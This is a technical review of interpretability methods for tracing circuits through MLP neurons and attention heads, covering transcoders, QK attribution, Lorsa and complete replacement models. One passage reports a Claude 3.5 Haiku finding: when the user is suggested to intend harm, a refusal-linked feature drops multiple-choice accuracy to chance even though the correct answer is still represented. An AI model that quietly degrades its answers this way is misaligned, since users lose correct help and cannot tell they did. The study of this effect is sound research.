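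The choice of baseline may explain why Ameisen and colleagues found neurons so much worse. They removed neurons with low activations and used the rest. Arora and colleagues argue that the relevant comparison would keep all neurons and trace the output back through them with gradients. The greater-than comparison by Dunefsky and colleagues has a similar weakness, because it picked neurons by how much they vary rather than by their effect on the answer.

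Neurons also have fixed input and output weights, so they offer some of what a transcoder was meant to provide. Take an upstream neuron with activation hᵢ that writes the vector wᵢ, and a later neuron at the same token whose rows in W_gate and W_up are p and q. Without normalisation, the RelP rules make the direct edge

½ · σ · [u (p · wᵢ) + g (q · wᵢ)] · hᵢ

where g and u are the later neuron's two inputs, p · x and q · x, and σ is its frozen SiLU factor. The two dot products are the same for every prompt, but g, u and σ are not. A pair of transcoder features has one fixed weight; a pair of neurons has two, and the prompt decides how they combine.

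Arora and colleagues repeated on Llama a well-known case from Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method gave 257 neurons high scores. They picked 23 of these by hand, and the 23 fell into the same six groups that Anthropic's researchers had found with cross-layer transcoders, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's answer as expected for five of the six. For example, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model named capitals of other states. A single neuron in layer 23 was enough to make the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of 50 such questions. The interventions are good evidence that these neurons matter, but the match with Anthropic's groups is weaker evidence because the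 researchers knew which groups to look for when they picked the neurons.

### What an MLP dictionary still adds

If the aim is to find a small set of MLP nodes that controls a behaviour, these results remove most of the reason to train a dictionary. Neurons are already part of the model, so they need no training and have no reconstruction error. The objection that all-component graphs need too many autoencoders is therefore weaker for the MLP than for attention.

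The most direct reply so far, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), largely supports this. It examines 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and finds that many of their features are copies of neurons. A feature counts as a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of one neuron. There are few neuron features in early layers, but in the late layers of the Gemma 3 models they account for 58% of all feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest.

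Shabalin and Piotrowski also reran the thresholding baseline, which keeps only the strongest neurons, on Gemma 3 4B. It gave poor results, as Ameisen and colleagues had reported. After they trained one linear map to correct the pruned output, the model's next-token probabilities stayed closer to the original's than with transcoders, although the reconstruction of the MLP output was still much worse. They infer that part of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't matter for the model's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the map was trained directly to preserve next-token probabilities, while transcoders are usually trained only to reconstruct the MLP output.

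Their case against the remaining features is less settled. They trained transcoders twice from different random starts and report that the features that recur are those that match neurons. In a dictionary of 32,000 features, 7,600 of the 9,800 recurring features did match a neuron. With a million features, only 10,500 of the 22,000 recurring features did. So wide transcoders also learn many recurring features that don't match any single neuron.

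Dictionaries still have a clear advantage over individual neurons for detecting specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for detectors of 1,500 two-word phrases. Judged by the text that activated it most, the best transcoder feature responded to its phrase in 76% of cases. For individual neurons the figure was close to zero, even though a classifier using neuron activations could detect the phrases almost perfectly.

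A small circuit of neurons can still be hard to interpret. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests, a neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of a transcoder feature, but its weaker activations mixed several meanings. One of the most important neurons in Arora and colleagues' agreement circuit responds positively to the English pronoun "it" and negatively to various Russian nouns and pronouns. They concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. When they pruned edges instead of neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness.

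Results from the small model of Korznikov and colleagues suggest how much of this is due to the neurons themselves. A language model used short descriptions of neurons to predict when they are active, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. It was right 87% of the time for the model with eight active neurons per layer and 61% for an ordinary transformer with the same loss. Arora and colleagues think gated MLPs may make neurons more specialised. The ordinary transformer had none, so the 61% could understate how readable the neurons of current models are.

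Attention heads have no equivalent of MLP neurons, because no nonlinear function acts separately on each coordinate of a head's value vector. One could rotate the 64 coordinates of a GPT-2 head and undo the rotation in the output projection without changing what the model computes, so the individual coordinates are not natural units. A circuit must therefore represent attention with either whole heads, which often do several jobs, or features from a dictionary trained on the attention output or on the residual stream that the heads read and write.

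## Explaining attention with residual features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers at Anthropic have tried several ways of including attention in feature circuits. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they settled on using residual features as the nodes and attributing the edges to attention heads. One prompt that led them to this choice was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally".

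Ameisen and colleagues had drawn an attribution graph for this prompt, using cross-layer transcoders and frozen attention. Its strong edges run from features for "Sally" at the first mention straight to the output "Sally". The model did copy the name from there, but the graph doesn't show why the attention heads attended to "Sally" and not to "visiting" or "sad". Ameisen and colleagues concede that this is almost a step backwards, because earlier work on two-layer models had already explained the behaviour. In that explanation, an induction head attends to "Sally" because the token before it, "Aunt", matches the current token.

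The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, where the right option was "(B) 1945". The graph traced the answer "B" to features on that option but didn't show the step that picked out 1945. Freezing attention can also hide a word's influence. When a model completed the acronym of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had hardly any effect in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where heads attend.

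### Too many paths between two features

A transcoder graph also fails to show which heads carried an edge. Information on its way from one transcoder feature to another can, at every attention layer in between, either stay on the skip connection or pass through one of the heads. With H heads per layer and L layers between the features, that makes

(H + 1)^L

possible paths, even before one counts the token positions they might visit on the way. In a model with 12 heads per layer, such as GPT-2 Small, there are 13 paths across one layer, 28,561 across four and about 138 billion across ten. Kamath and colleagues note that cross-layer transcoders have the same problem. They think a search algorithm might find the few paths that matter, but they didn't try one.

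One can also change the model so that fewer routes exist. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrains GPT-2 so that most of its attention weights are exactly zero. Across ten attribution graphs covering four tasks, including IOI and greater-than, the retrained model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than the ordinary one to account for 90% of the attribution. However, the explanation then applies to the retrained model, and it isn't possible to retrain every model one wants to explain.

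Kamath and colleagues instead place features at every attention layer, so that no edge passes through two heads in succession. They tried three kinds of features: multi-token transcoders, autoencoders on attention outputs alongside the usual transcoders, and autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer.

### Replacing the attention layer

The multi-token transcoders followed a more ambitious attempt that stalled. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, describe it among several preliminary results from earlier in 2025. They trained an "attention replacement layer", which has many more heads than the original layer and learns to produce the same output from the same input. Each new head was supposed to do one simple job, and to encourage this they penalised

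[N(W_QK) · N(W_OV)]^β, with β between ½ and 1

where N is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. In theory this favours separate heads for unrelated patterns of tokens, while induction, which has to copy many different tokens, stays together in one head.

Because the new heads compute their own attention patterns, such a layer could have explained both where attention goes and what it moves. Some heads performed induction or responded to specific patterns, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues mostly blame the training, which they found difficult to scale to many heads and to improve without a clear measure for comparing versions. They still believe the approach could work.

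Multi-token transcoders solve an easier problem, since they take the attention patterns from the original heads. Each feature i has an activation at the source position s, a mixture of heads that carries it to the destination t, and a direction dᵢ that it writes there:

aᵢ(s) = ReLU(eᵢ · x(s) + cᵢ)

Pᵢ(t,s) = Σ_h ℓᵢ,h · A_h(t,s)

ŷ(t) = Σᵢ dᵢ Σₛ Pᵢ(t,s) · aᵢ(s)

The learned weights ℓᵢ,h are the same on every prompt. Suppose a feature has weight 0.7 on one head and 0.3 on another, and these heads attend from position t to "Sally" with strengths 0.9 and 0.4. The feature's attention from t to "Sally" is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75, so an activation of 2 at "Sally" contributes 1.5 at t. An extra "head" that attends only to the current position allows a feature's activation to stay at its position.

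Jermyn and colleagues trained 100,000 such features on one layer of an 18-layer model. One feature attends to whatever breaks a pattern, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. When the researchers restricted each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. This suggests that the model spreads some attention behaviours over several heads, and that a single head is therefore not always a natural unit.

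The team also added features from autoencoders trained on attention outputs to graphs built with cross-layer transcoders. These features showed the layer and position of each attention step, but the team found them less useful than expected because they often resembled features already in the transcoder graph or were easy to guess from those. This judgement is informal, but the team had both kinds of graph to compare. It is less favourable to attention dictionaries than the counting example in Pythia-70M.

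### Why they chose the residual stream

Kamath and colleagues adopted residual autoencoders because the other two designs accumulated so much error in the residual stream from layer to layer that error nodes dominated the attributions.

The same thing happens in Ge and colleagues' graphs without residual features, where the errors of all attention and MLP dictionaries add up in the stream. At layer 20, the sum contains about 40 errors, compared with one for an autoencoder on the stream itself.

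Tracing through residual autoencoders leaves less error at each step but takes more steps. If 95% of each feature's input comes from features one layer back and 5% from an error node, a trace through 20 layers keeps only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the original influence. The pass-through features also reappear in the trace.

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that edges through MLPs are no longer linear, unlike edges between transcoder features. They describe the choice as one "for now". They report that error builds up, but don't give the measurements others would need to weigh this against the drawback. Better transcoders could change this trade-off.

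Their published formulas assume a separate residual autoencoder for each layer. Later Anthropic papers that use the same method take their features from a crosscoder, a single dictionary shared by many layers. Kamath and colleagues call the extension to crosscoders straightforward.

### Which heads carry an edge

The "head loadings" of Kamath and colleagues divide the attention part of an edge between adjacent layers among the heads. For a source feature with activation a_s and direction v_s at position p_s, and a target feature with activation a_t and direction v_t at position p_t, the loading of head h is

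a_s · a_t · (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) · A_h(p_t, p_s)

Here V_h reads from the residual stream and O_h writes back to it, so O_h V_h is the matrix W_OV of earlier formulas. The bracket measures how strongly the head maps the source's direction to the target's, and A_h is the head's attention to the source's position. The factor a_t makes an edge larger when its target is strongly active, but it doesn't change the heads' relative shares.

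For example, let a_s be 2 and a_t be 3. One head has a bracket of 0.5 and attention of 0.9, which gives a loading of 2.7. A second has a bracket of 1.5 but attention of only 0.1, which gives a loading of 0.9. A third also has attention of 0.9, but it contributes nothing because it moves other information and its bracket is zero. The first head therefore carries 75% of the attention part. The attention pattern alone would not distinguish the first head from the third, since both have the same attention weight.

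### Why a head attended there

A head's attention score for two positions, before the softmax turns scores into weights, depends on the residual stream at both. With t for the attending position and s for the attended one,

score(t,s) = x(t)ᵀ W_QK x(s) / √d

where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K combines the head's query and key matrices, and d is the number of dimensions in the head. Now write each stream as features plus a bias plus an error:

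x(t) = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ + b + ε(t)

x(s) = Σⱼ aⱼ′ vⱼ + b + ε(s)

Multiplying out the two sums gives nine groups of terms. One contains only pairs of features, three contain the bias but no error, and five contain an error:

score(t,s) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ′ wᵢⱼ + bias terms + error terms

wᵢⱼ = vᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ / √d

The terms add up exactly to the score if one replaces the normalisation step before attention with a linear map. Kamath and colleagues call this expansion QK attribution. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* derives the same expansion without the error terms and treats the wᵢⱼ as potentials to be weighted by the activations on a prompt.

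This example uses invented numbers for the second "Aunt" attending to "Sally". The activations are in brackets, and the four values of wᵢⱼ are 0.5, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.

| | "name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sally" (3) | "first name" at "Sally" (1) |
|---|---|---|
| "title before a name" at "Aunt" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.6 |
| "sadness" at "Aunt" (1) | 1 × 3 × (−0.1) = −0.3 | 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 |

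The feature pairs contribute 3.3. If the bias terms add 0.4 and the error terms 0.3, the score is 4.0, and three quarters of it comes from a single pair. Real tables are much larger. With a hundred active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for one head and one pair of positions. Ameisen and colleagues had warned that the number of pairs would grow this quickly. Kamath and colleagues sort the pairs by size and can also add up all the pairs that share a feature.

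None of this requires an attention dictionary, because the pairs consist of residual features at two positions and the rest comes from the head's own weights. An earlier informal post, *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams*, tried the idea by feeding the feature directions from Gemma Scope's published layer 12 residual dictionary into the attention of layer 13. An autoencoder on the attention output couldn't replace these residual features, because its input is computed after the head has applied its attention pattern. Jermyn and colleagues say that such autoencoders don't help to explain how the patterns form.

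Attention scores can also be explained with other features, as long as they sum to the residual stream. Ge and colleagues used features of the sublayers' outputs in GPT-2 Small, and Kissane and colleagues paired attention features with residual ones. Both mostly examined heads that earlier studies had singled out. Kamath and colleagues add a systematic way to find the heads that carry an edge, and then the feature pairs behind those heads' attention.

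Other methods decompose queries and keys directly. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* argues that using separate encoders for the two would find the concepts involved but not show which keys matter to which queries. Jermyn and colleagues tried to build the matching into the features by letting the i-th query feature interact only with the i-th key feature. Nearly all of the contribution came from about 1,000 induction features, and adding more features didn't help, so the method couldn't reproduce the attention patterns accurately. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) needs no autoencoder and looks for small subspaces of the query-key space in which query and key features align. But a graph whose nodes are residual features already contains both the query feature and the key feature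 of every pair.

### Aunt Sally and Aunt Mary Sue

A note on Anthropic's interpretability research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, describes induction as two steps involving features. First, a previous-token head reads a feature X at one position and writes a feature for "the previous token was X" at the next. An induction head then attends from a later occurrence of X to the position with that second feature, and copies what is there.

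Kamath and colleagues found both steps in Haiku. At the first "Sally", the same few heads carry nearly all the strong edges from "Aunt" features to features for "the last token was Aunt". Their attention scores come mainly from one interaction, between "first name" features at "Sally" and features at "Aunt" for titles like "Mr." that precede names. These heads therefore connect names with their titles, which is more specific than always attending to the previous token.

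At the second "Aunt", another small set of heads carries the edges that lead to the answer "Sally". The feature pairs suggest two overlapping preferences, one for names in general and one for names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads with high loadings, roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, and scaled down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only where these heads compute their attention scores. The heads could still copy the name if they attended to it. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

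This experiment tests the influence that frozen attention leaves out. It also revealed redundancy like that of the backup heads in IOI. When Kamath and colleagues froze the patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect, presumably because later heads compensate when their patterns aren't frozen.

A variant with "Aunt Mary Sue" shows that several feature interactions can add up in one attention score. A "Mary" feature at the second "Mary" interacts with a "token after Mary" feature at "Sue", and features for names of aunts and uncles at the two positions also interact. The cross terms between these two pairs are weak, so the table of interactions has two large entries on the diagonal and little elsewhere. Such a table has rank 2, so no single combined query feature and key feature could reproduce it. The query bias also interacts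 with general name features, which gives these heads some tendency to attend to names regardless of context.

In the prompt 'Le contraire de "petit" est "', Haiku answers "grand". Earlier work at Anthropic had suggested that some heads turn a word's meaning into its opposite, but the attribution graph for this prompt could not confirm this. The new analysis found a limited set of heads on the edges from "small" to "large", with features for "opposite" on the query side and for adjectives on the key side. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features on the query side, Haiku began to produce French words close in meaning to "small", such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the adjective features had a similar but weaker effect.

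### Selecting the right answer

For the question about World War II, the edges into the answer "B" also run through a fairly small set of heads, which attend to "correct answer" features at the option. Part of the attention score comes from the query bias, so it is always present, and another part appears only when features at the final position indicate that a multiple-choice answer is due. Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C, and report that the results confirmed the mechanism.

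Anthropic's later *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives stronger evidence because it covers many prompts. It used 129 two-option questions, all of which Haiku answered correctly without added context. When a sentence before the question suggested that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, but the heads that normally select the answer no longer attended reliably to that option.

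The feature pairs suggested a reason for the drop in accuracy. One query feature, usually active when the model refuses a harmful request and offers an alternative, interacts negatively with key features for harmful phrases. In one of the answer-selecting heads, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average of 1,000 random pairs, while the feature's interaction with "correct answer" features was negligible. Suppressing this feature restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only on the query side of some middle-layer heads was enough, so the feature seems to act through attention scores.

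The key side of the explanation is less secure. For this interaction to favour the wrong option, the harm features should be more active on the right one. Suppressing them there should then raise accuracy, but it did not do so consistently. However, adding a harm feature to the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Anthropic suggests that the model may spread its assessment of harm over many features and layers. Error terms also interact with the refusal feature in ways the researchers haven't worked out.

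### Yellow bananas and sums

The most surprising case is a question about whether a banana is yellow. Haiku answers "Yes", and if "red" replaces "yellow" it answers "No". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence of the expected step, in which the model recalls the colour of a banana and compares it with the stated one.

The answer "Yes" traces back to a feature for plausible properties of things, and "No" to one for discordant statements. Both features receive strong input from the token "banana", but the input features there are mostly general ones for nouns, and the differences between the two prompts don't explain why they lead to opposite conclusions. The residual features and total edges alone would therefore show similar inputs leading to opposite answers.

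A set of heads that Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads carries the edge in the yellow case, and a different set, the discordance heads, carries it in the red case. The pair of "yellow" and "banana" features raises the attention score in the concordance heads and lowers it in the discordance heads, while "red" and "banana" do the reverse. The comparison thus takes place in the attention scores, and the heads' outputs depend on which set attended.

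To check this, the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, only on the query side of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of even one head of either type could change the answer. Going from "No" to "Yes" took larger changes, which might mean that the model answers "Yes" only when several concordance heads detect a match.

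The same heads respond to sums. In "18+5=23?", a feature at "23" for numbers that are five apart interacts with the "5" feature, positively in the concordance heads and negatively in the discordance heads. When "6" replaces "5", the signs reverse. Again, there was no clear evidence that the model works out the sum first.

The eigenvalues of W_QK provide a further check that doesn't depend on the dictionary. If v is an eigenvector of W_QK with eigenvalue λ, then vᵀ W_QK v = λ‖v‖², so a positive eigenvalue means that the same content at both positions raises the score. The eigenvalues tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads, as expected of heads that detect matches and mismatches. It remains unclear what these heads read from "banana" to produce their output, and what range of properties they can compare.

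### Competition, position and errors

QK attribution explains an attention score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all other positions. In the invented example, "Sally" had a score of 4.0. If the only other position has a score of 1.0, the softmax gives "Sally" 95% of the attention. If a second name with a score of 4.0 is added, the share for "Sally" falls to 49%, although none of the terms in its table have changed.

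The ratio of two positions' attention weights is the exponential of the difference between their scores, and this difference also expands into feature pairs. The expansion explains why a head attended more to "Sally" than to "visiting", once someone has chosen "visiting" for the comparison. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at every position, including negative contributions, but they have no automatic way to find the competing positions and inhibitory effects that matter.

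Another gap is that the case studies ignore position. Kamath and colleagues derive the method for plain attention layers, but many current models, including Gemma and Llama, use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions. The score then depends on information that isn't in the residual stream. The expansion still works, but each wᵢⱼ becomes a function of the distance between the two tokens. If a text mentions several people with titles, "Sally" should attend to the nearest title, and the feature pairs in the study don't show how it does so.

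Errors can also end the trace before it reaches the mechanism of interest. In the question about World War II, the "correct answer" features on "1945" seem to combine features for that year with features for the end of the war in the question. Error nodes hide the inputs that come from other tokens, so Kamath and colleagues couldn't establish how the model recognises the right year. They explained how the heads find the option marked as correct, but only partly explained how the model marks it.

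A mechanism found on one prompt also doesn't define what a head does elsewhere. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) examined some of Haiku's heads on ordinary text. None of the strongest examples for an answer-selecting head were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to attend more generally to content that the model has marked as relevant to what it is about to write. The features involved are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. A list of residual feature pairs can therefore make one general operation look like many unrelated ones.

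In another case, the residual features explained attention that the tokens alone could not. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". The feature pair that contributed most was an Ivory Coast feature and a Zambia feature, which an earlier head had written at "a". The head seems to connect a place with something that doesn't belong with it. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

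In a review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues noted that nobody had yet reproduced the attention extension on open models. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for interpretability tools, has since added graphs with QK tracing. These graphs use sparse substitutes for the attention layers.

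## Replacing attention and MLPs together in Qwen3-1.7B

Kamath and colleagues explain an edge between two residual features by naming the attention heads that carry it and asking why those heads attended where they did. This works best when each head does one job. If a head does several, its attention pattern combines all of them, so an explanation of the pattern may be mostly about jobs unrelated to the edge. The strongest argument for giving attention its own sparse units, as transcoders do for MLPs, is that heads may be the wrong units of analysis.

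### Attention superposition

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, suppose that an attention layer performs many simple operations, which they call attention units. Each unit attends between certain kinds of tokens, reading specific information from one and writing specific information to the other. Under the attention superposition hypothesis, a layer has more units than heads, one head serves several units, and one unit can draw on several heads.

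There is good evidence that heads do several jobs. Successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and 1 into 2, also complete acronyms, copy tokens and help with greater-than comparisons. Kissane and colleagues' analysis of GPT-2 Small points the same way for most of its heads. (He and colleagues cite an earlier inspection of the same model's heads as a failure to interpret more than 90% of them. That would be weaker evidence, because a head that nobody can interpret might still be doing a single obscure job.)

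It is harder to show that one job can involve several heads. Anthropic researchers built a toy example with five units in two heads, but it shows only that this is possible. In real models, several heads often contribute to a single feature of an attention-output SAE. Jermyn and colleagues' multi-token transcoders also performed worse when each feature could use only one head.

He et al. also trained sparse units on each attention layer of Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model, and calculated what share of each unit's output came from each original head. They then counted the heads needed to account for more than 90% of that output. One head was enough for about half of the units, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three and the remaining eighth needed more. In the main text, they describe about 25% of units as spread over several heads, which matches the share needing three or more.

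The count depends on the 90% cutoff. A unit that gets 89% of its output from one head and 6% from another counts as spread over two heads, although most people would assign it to the first. The count also relies on the assumption that the trained units are the model's real ones.

One unit, which performs induction for the word "you", shows why the spread matters. After "thank you" has occurred once, the unit predicts "you" at the next "thank". Its output comes in almost equal parts from heads 5.0 and 5.7. But when He and colleagues measured how much each head contributes to induction in general, head 5.0 scored 4.00 and head 5.7 only 0.62. Someone who studied only the most important induction head would therefore miss about half of this unit's output.

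### Thousands of heads with one output each

He and colleagues' method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention or Lorsa, replaces an attention layer with a much larger set of heads, each of which can write in only one direction. It computes the output in four steps:

1. Each group of Lorsa heads computes an attention pattern from the vectors that enter the layer, using query and key matrices as an ordinary head does.
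2. Each head i reads a single number from every position s, the dot product of a learned vector vᵢ with x(s).
3. It adds up these numbers, weighted by its group's attention pattern.
4. At each token, the layer keeps the K heads with the largest sums and sets the others to zero. Each remaining head writes its sum in its own direction oᵢ.

With A_g for the pattern of the group to which head i belongs, the activation of the head at position t and the output of the layer are

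zᵢ(t) = Σₛ A_g(t,s) · (vᵢ · x(s))

ŷ(t) = Σᵢ zᵢ(t) oᵢ, over the K heads that remain

Training minimises the squared distance between ŷ and the output of the original attention layer. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to "Sally", where its value is 3.0, and 20% to other tokens, where its value is 0.5. Its activation is 2.4 + 0.1 = 2.5, 96% of which comes from "Sally".

Jermyn and colleagues had the same goal for their attention replacement layer, which they found hard to train. They used a penalty to encourage simple heads, whereas Lorsa enforces simplicity by limiting each head to one output direction and each token to K active heads.

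He et al. trained Lorsa on every layer of Pythia-160M and Llama 3.1 8B, using 800 million tokens for each model. The table gives the sizes for one layer.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | 6,144 | 32,768 |
| Separate attention patterns in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
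| Parameters, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

The replacements for Llama's 32 attention layers have about 16 billion parameters, twice as many as the whole model. Each Lorsa head has four parameters per dimension of the residual stream, compared with two for an SAE feature.

The third row of the table shows the design's main compromise. In Pythia, 64 Lorsa heads share each attention pattern, although the hypothesis suggests that every unit should have its own. Each group is almost an ordinary attention head with 64 sparse output dimensions. He and colleagues shared the patterns to save parameters, after finding that simpler patterns for individual heads made the reconstruction much worse. They acknowledge that sharing makes it doubtful whether one can understand each head independently.

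Another of their experiments suggests that new attention patterns add little to the reconstruction. Lorsa left 11.2 or 11.3% of the variance unexplained when it could learn its own patterns, depending on how training started, and 12.4% when it had to keep the original heads' query and key matrices. He et al. conclude that Lorsa learns something the original matrices don't contain. This is true, but most of the reconstruction comes from dividing up what the existing heads write. The learned patterns may still be easier to interpret, which this experiment didn't test.

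### What an SAE on attention outputs lacks

An attention-output SAE also describes the layer's output as a sum of a few directions, but it computes its activations from the finished output, so it has no attention pattern of its own. One can split a feature's activation by head and source token, but to explain why the information came from those tokens, one has to go back to the patterns of all the heads involved. A Lorsa head has only one pattern to explain, even if the original model spreads the computation over several heads.

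He and colleagues found that the "you" head attends from a token X, such as "thank", "with" or "do", to an earlier "you" that follows another X. It reads features for "you" and "your" there and writes in a direction that promotes "you" as the next word. To get this description, they also trained SAEs on the vectors entering and leaving the layer. Lorsa doesn't label its own inputs, so explaining the head still requires features for what it reads.

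He et al. compared Lorsa with an SAE of the same parameter count on one layer of Pythia-160M and found that Lorsa reconstructs the attention output less accurately. They consider the difference reasonable because the SAE, unlike Lorsa, receives the vector it has to reproduce. This can't be the whole explanation, since transcoders have the same disadvantage as Lorsa and still match SAEs on MLP outputs. The SAE can also have twice as many features at that size, and attention may be harder to imitate than an MLP.

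To compare interpretability, He and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each Lorsa head or SAE feature from its eight strongest examples, then predict its behaviour on four more strong examples and four random ones. One version of the test covered how active the head or feature is at each token, and the other covered which earlier tokens contribute. They ran both versions on each of Pythia-160M's 12 layers, using 100 Lorsa heads and 100 SAE features per comparison. Lorsa scored significantly higher in six of the 24 comparisons and significantly lower in three. The other 15 showed no significant difference, so the two are about equally interpretable by this measure.

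He and colleagues also claim that Lorsa is better for finding circuits, especially when several heads compute a feature together. They base this on the single attention pattern and on examples. They compare Lorsa with SAEs, but not on circuit measures such as faithfulness at a given number of nodes. The claim is plausible for questions about why a model attended to a particular token, but nobody has shown that Lorsa circuits preserve more of a model's behaviour.

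### How Llama fetches the numbers in a sum

Given "36+62=", Llama 3.1 8B has to bring both numbers to the final position before it can add them. He et al. found six Lorsa heads in layers 15 and 16 that do this. They measured each head's activation on all sums with operands below 100 and separately described the tokens the head attends to.

| Number fetched | Sums on which the head is active | Tokens it attends to |
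|---|---|---|
| 36 | First number from 27 to 43 | Numbers near 30 |
| 36 | First number ends in 4, 5 or 6 | Numbers ending in 4 or 6 |
| 36 | First number ends in 6, 7 or 8 | Numbers ending in 7, sometimes 6 |
| 62 | Second number ends in 2 | Numbers ending in 2 |
| 62 | Second number from 55 to 99 | Numbers from 50 to 99 |
| 62 | Second number from 38 to 63 | Numbers near 50 |

Together, the conditions in the middle column identify both numbers, although no single head represents either one. For the first number, 6 is the only last digit in both lists, and 36 is the only number from 27 to 43 that ends in 6. For the second number, the two ranges overlap from 55 to 63, and 62 is the only number in that overlap that ends in 2.

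The descriptions in the last column are less exact. For example, 26 is also near 30 and ends in 6. The heads' precise activations presumably carry more information than either description, but the heads' roles also vary with the operation. For example, the fourth head in the table fires in additions when the second number ends in 2. It fires in subtractions when the smaller number ends in 2, in multiplications when the second number is 2 or 12, and in divisions only when the second number is 2.

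This is a good example of what separate attention units can add. A residual feature at the final position might show that the model has information about a number ending in 6, while the Lorsa heads show which part of the number each attention step brought there. However, He and colleagues found very similar features in SAEs, so the example supports having an attention dictionary more than it supports Lorsa. The six heads also only fetch the numbers, so explaining how the model adds them requires MLP features.

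### Joining the two kinds of units

OpenMOSS, the Fudan University group behind Lorsa, combined it with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. It introduced them in February 2026, according to the project page of *Llamascopium*, its software for training such dictionaries. In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia visitors could generate the graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a 28-layer model from Alibaba. Neuronpedia's Lorsa dictionaries for this model have about 16,000 heads per layer, with 64 active at each token.

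In a complete replacement model, the attention step that a transcoder graph leaves inside an edge becomes a node of its own. Leaving out normalisation and holding the attention pattern fixed, an upstream feature j at position s, with activation aⱼ and direction dⱼ, contributes

aⱼ · A_g(t,s) · (vᵢ · dⱼ)

to Lorsa head i at position t. That head in turn contributes

zᵢ(t) · (e_k · oᵢ)

to the input of a transcoder feature k at the same position, where e_k is the feature's encoder direction. Suppose a name feature has an activation of 2, the attention weight is 0.8, and the first dot product is 1.5. The Lorsa head then receives 2.4 from the name. If nothing else contributes and the second dot product is 0.5, it passes 1.2 on to the transcoder feature.

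These edges solve the problem of too many paths, which led Kamath and colleagues to put features at every layer of the residual stream. If Lorsa replaces every attention layer, any path through attention passes through a node, so a direct edge can only follow the skip connections, however many layers it crosses. Such a graph needs no residual dictionaries or pass-through features, and it separates attention from the MLPs at every step.

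The graphs also address why attention went to a particular token. For each Lorsa node, they list the single features and the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to the attention score, much like QK attribution. These lists explain an attention pattern shared by a whole group of Lorsa heads, although Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* says they explain why a Lorsa feature attends from one position to another.

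The groups of Lorsa heads that share a pattern can be large. The documentation for OpenMOSS's *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)* suggests starting with several times as many patterns as the model has heads, but allows as few patterns as heads. Qwen3-1.7B has 16 heads per layer, so the minimum would be 16 patterns per layer, each shared by about 1,000 Lorsa heads. Explaining one of those patterns would be no more specific than explaining an original head.

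### Whether the errors still build up

Complete replacement models have the structure that Kamath and colleagues rejected because errors built up in the residual stream. Each layer adds one error from Lorsa and one from the transcoder, so the stream contains 56 errors after the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B.

Better dictionaries could make the 56 errors small enough to tolerate. But Neuronpedia released the tool without reporting how closely the replacement model matches Qwen's predictions or what share of each graph consists of error nodes. The release includes a graph for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, but no interventions that test it. It therefore doesn't show whether the team has overcome the problem Anthropic's researchers reported.

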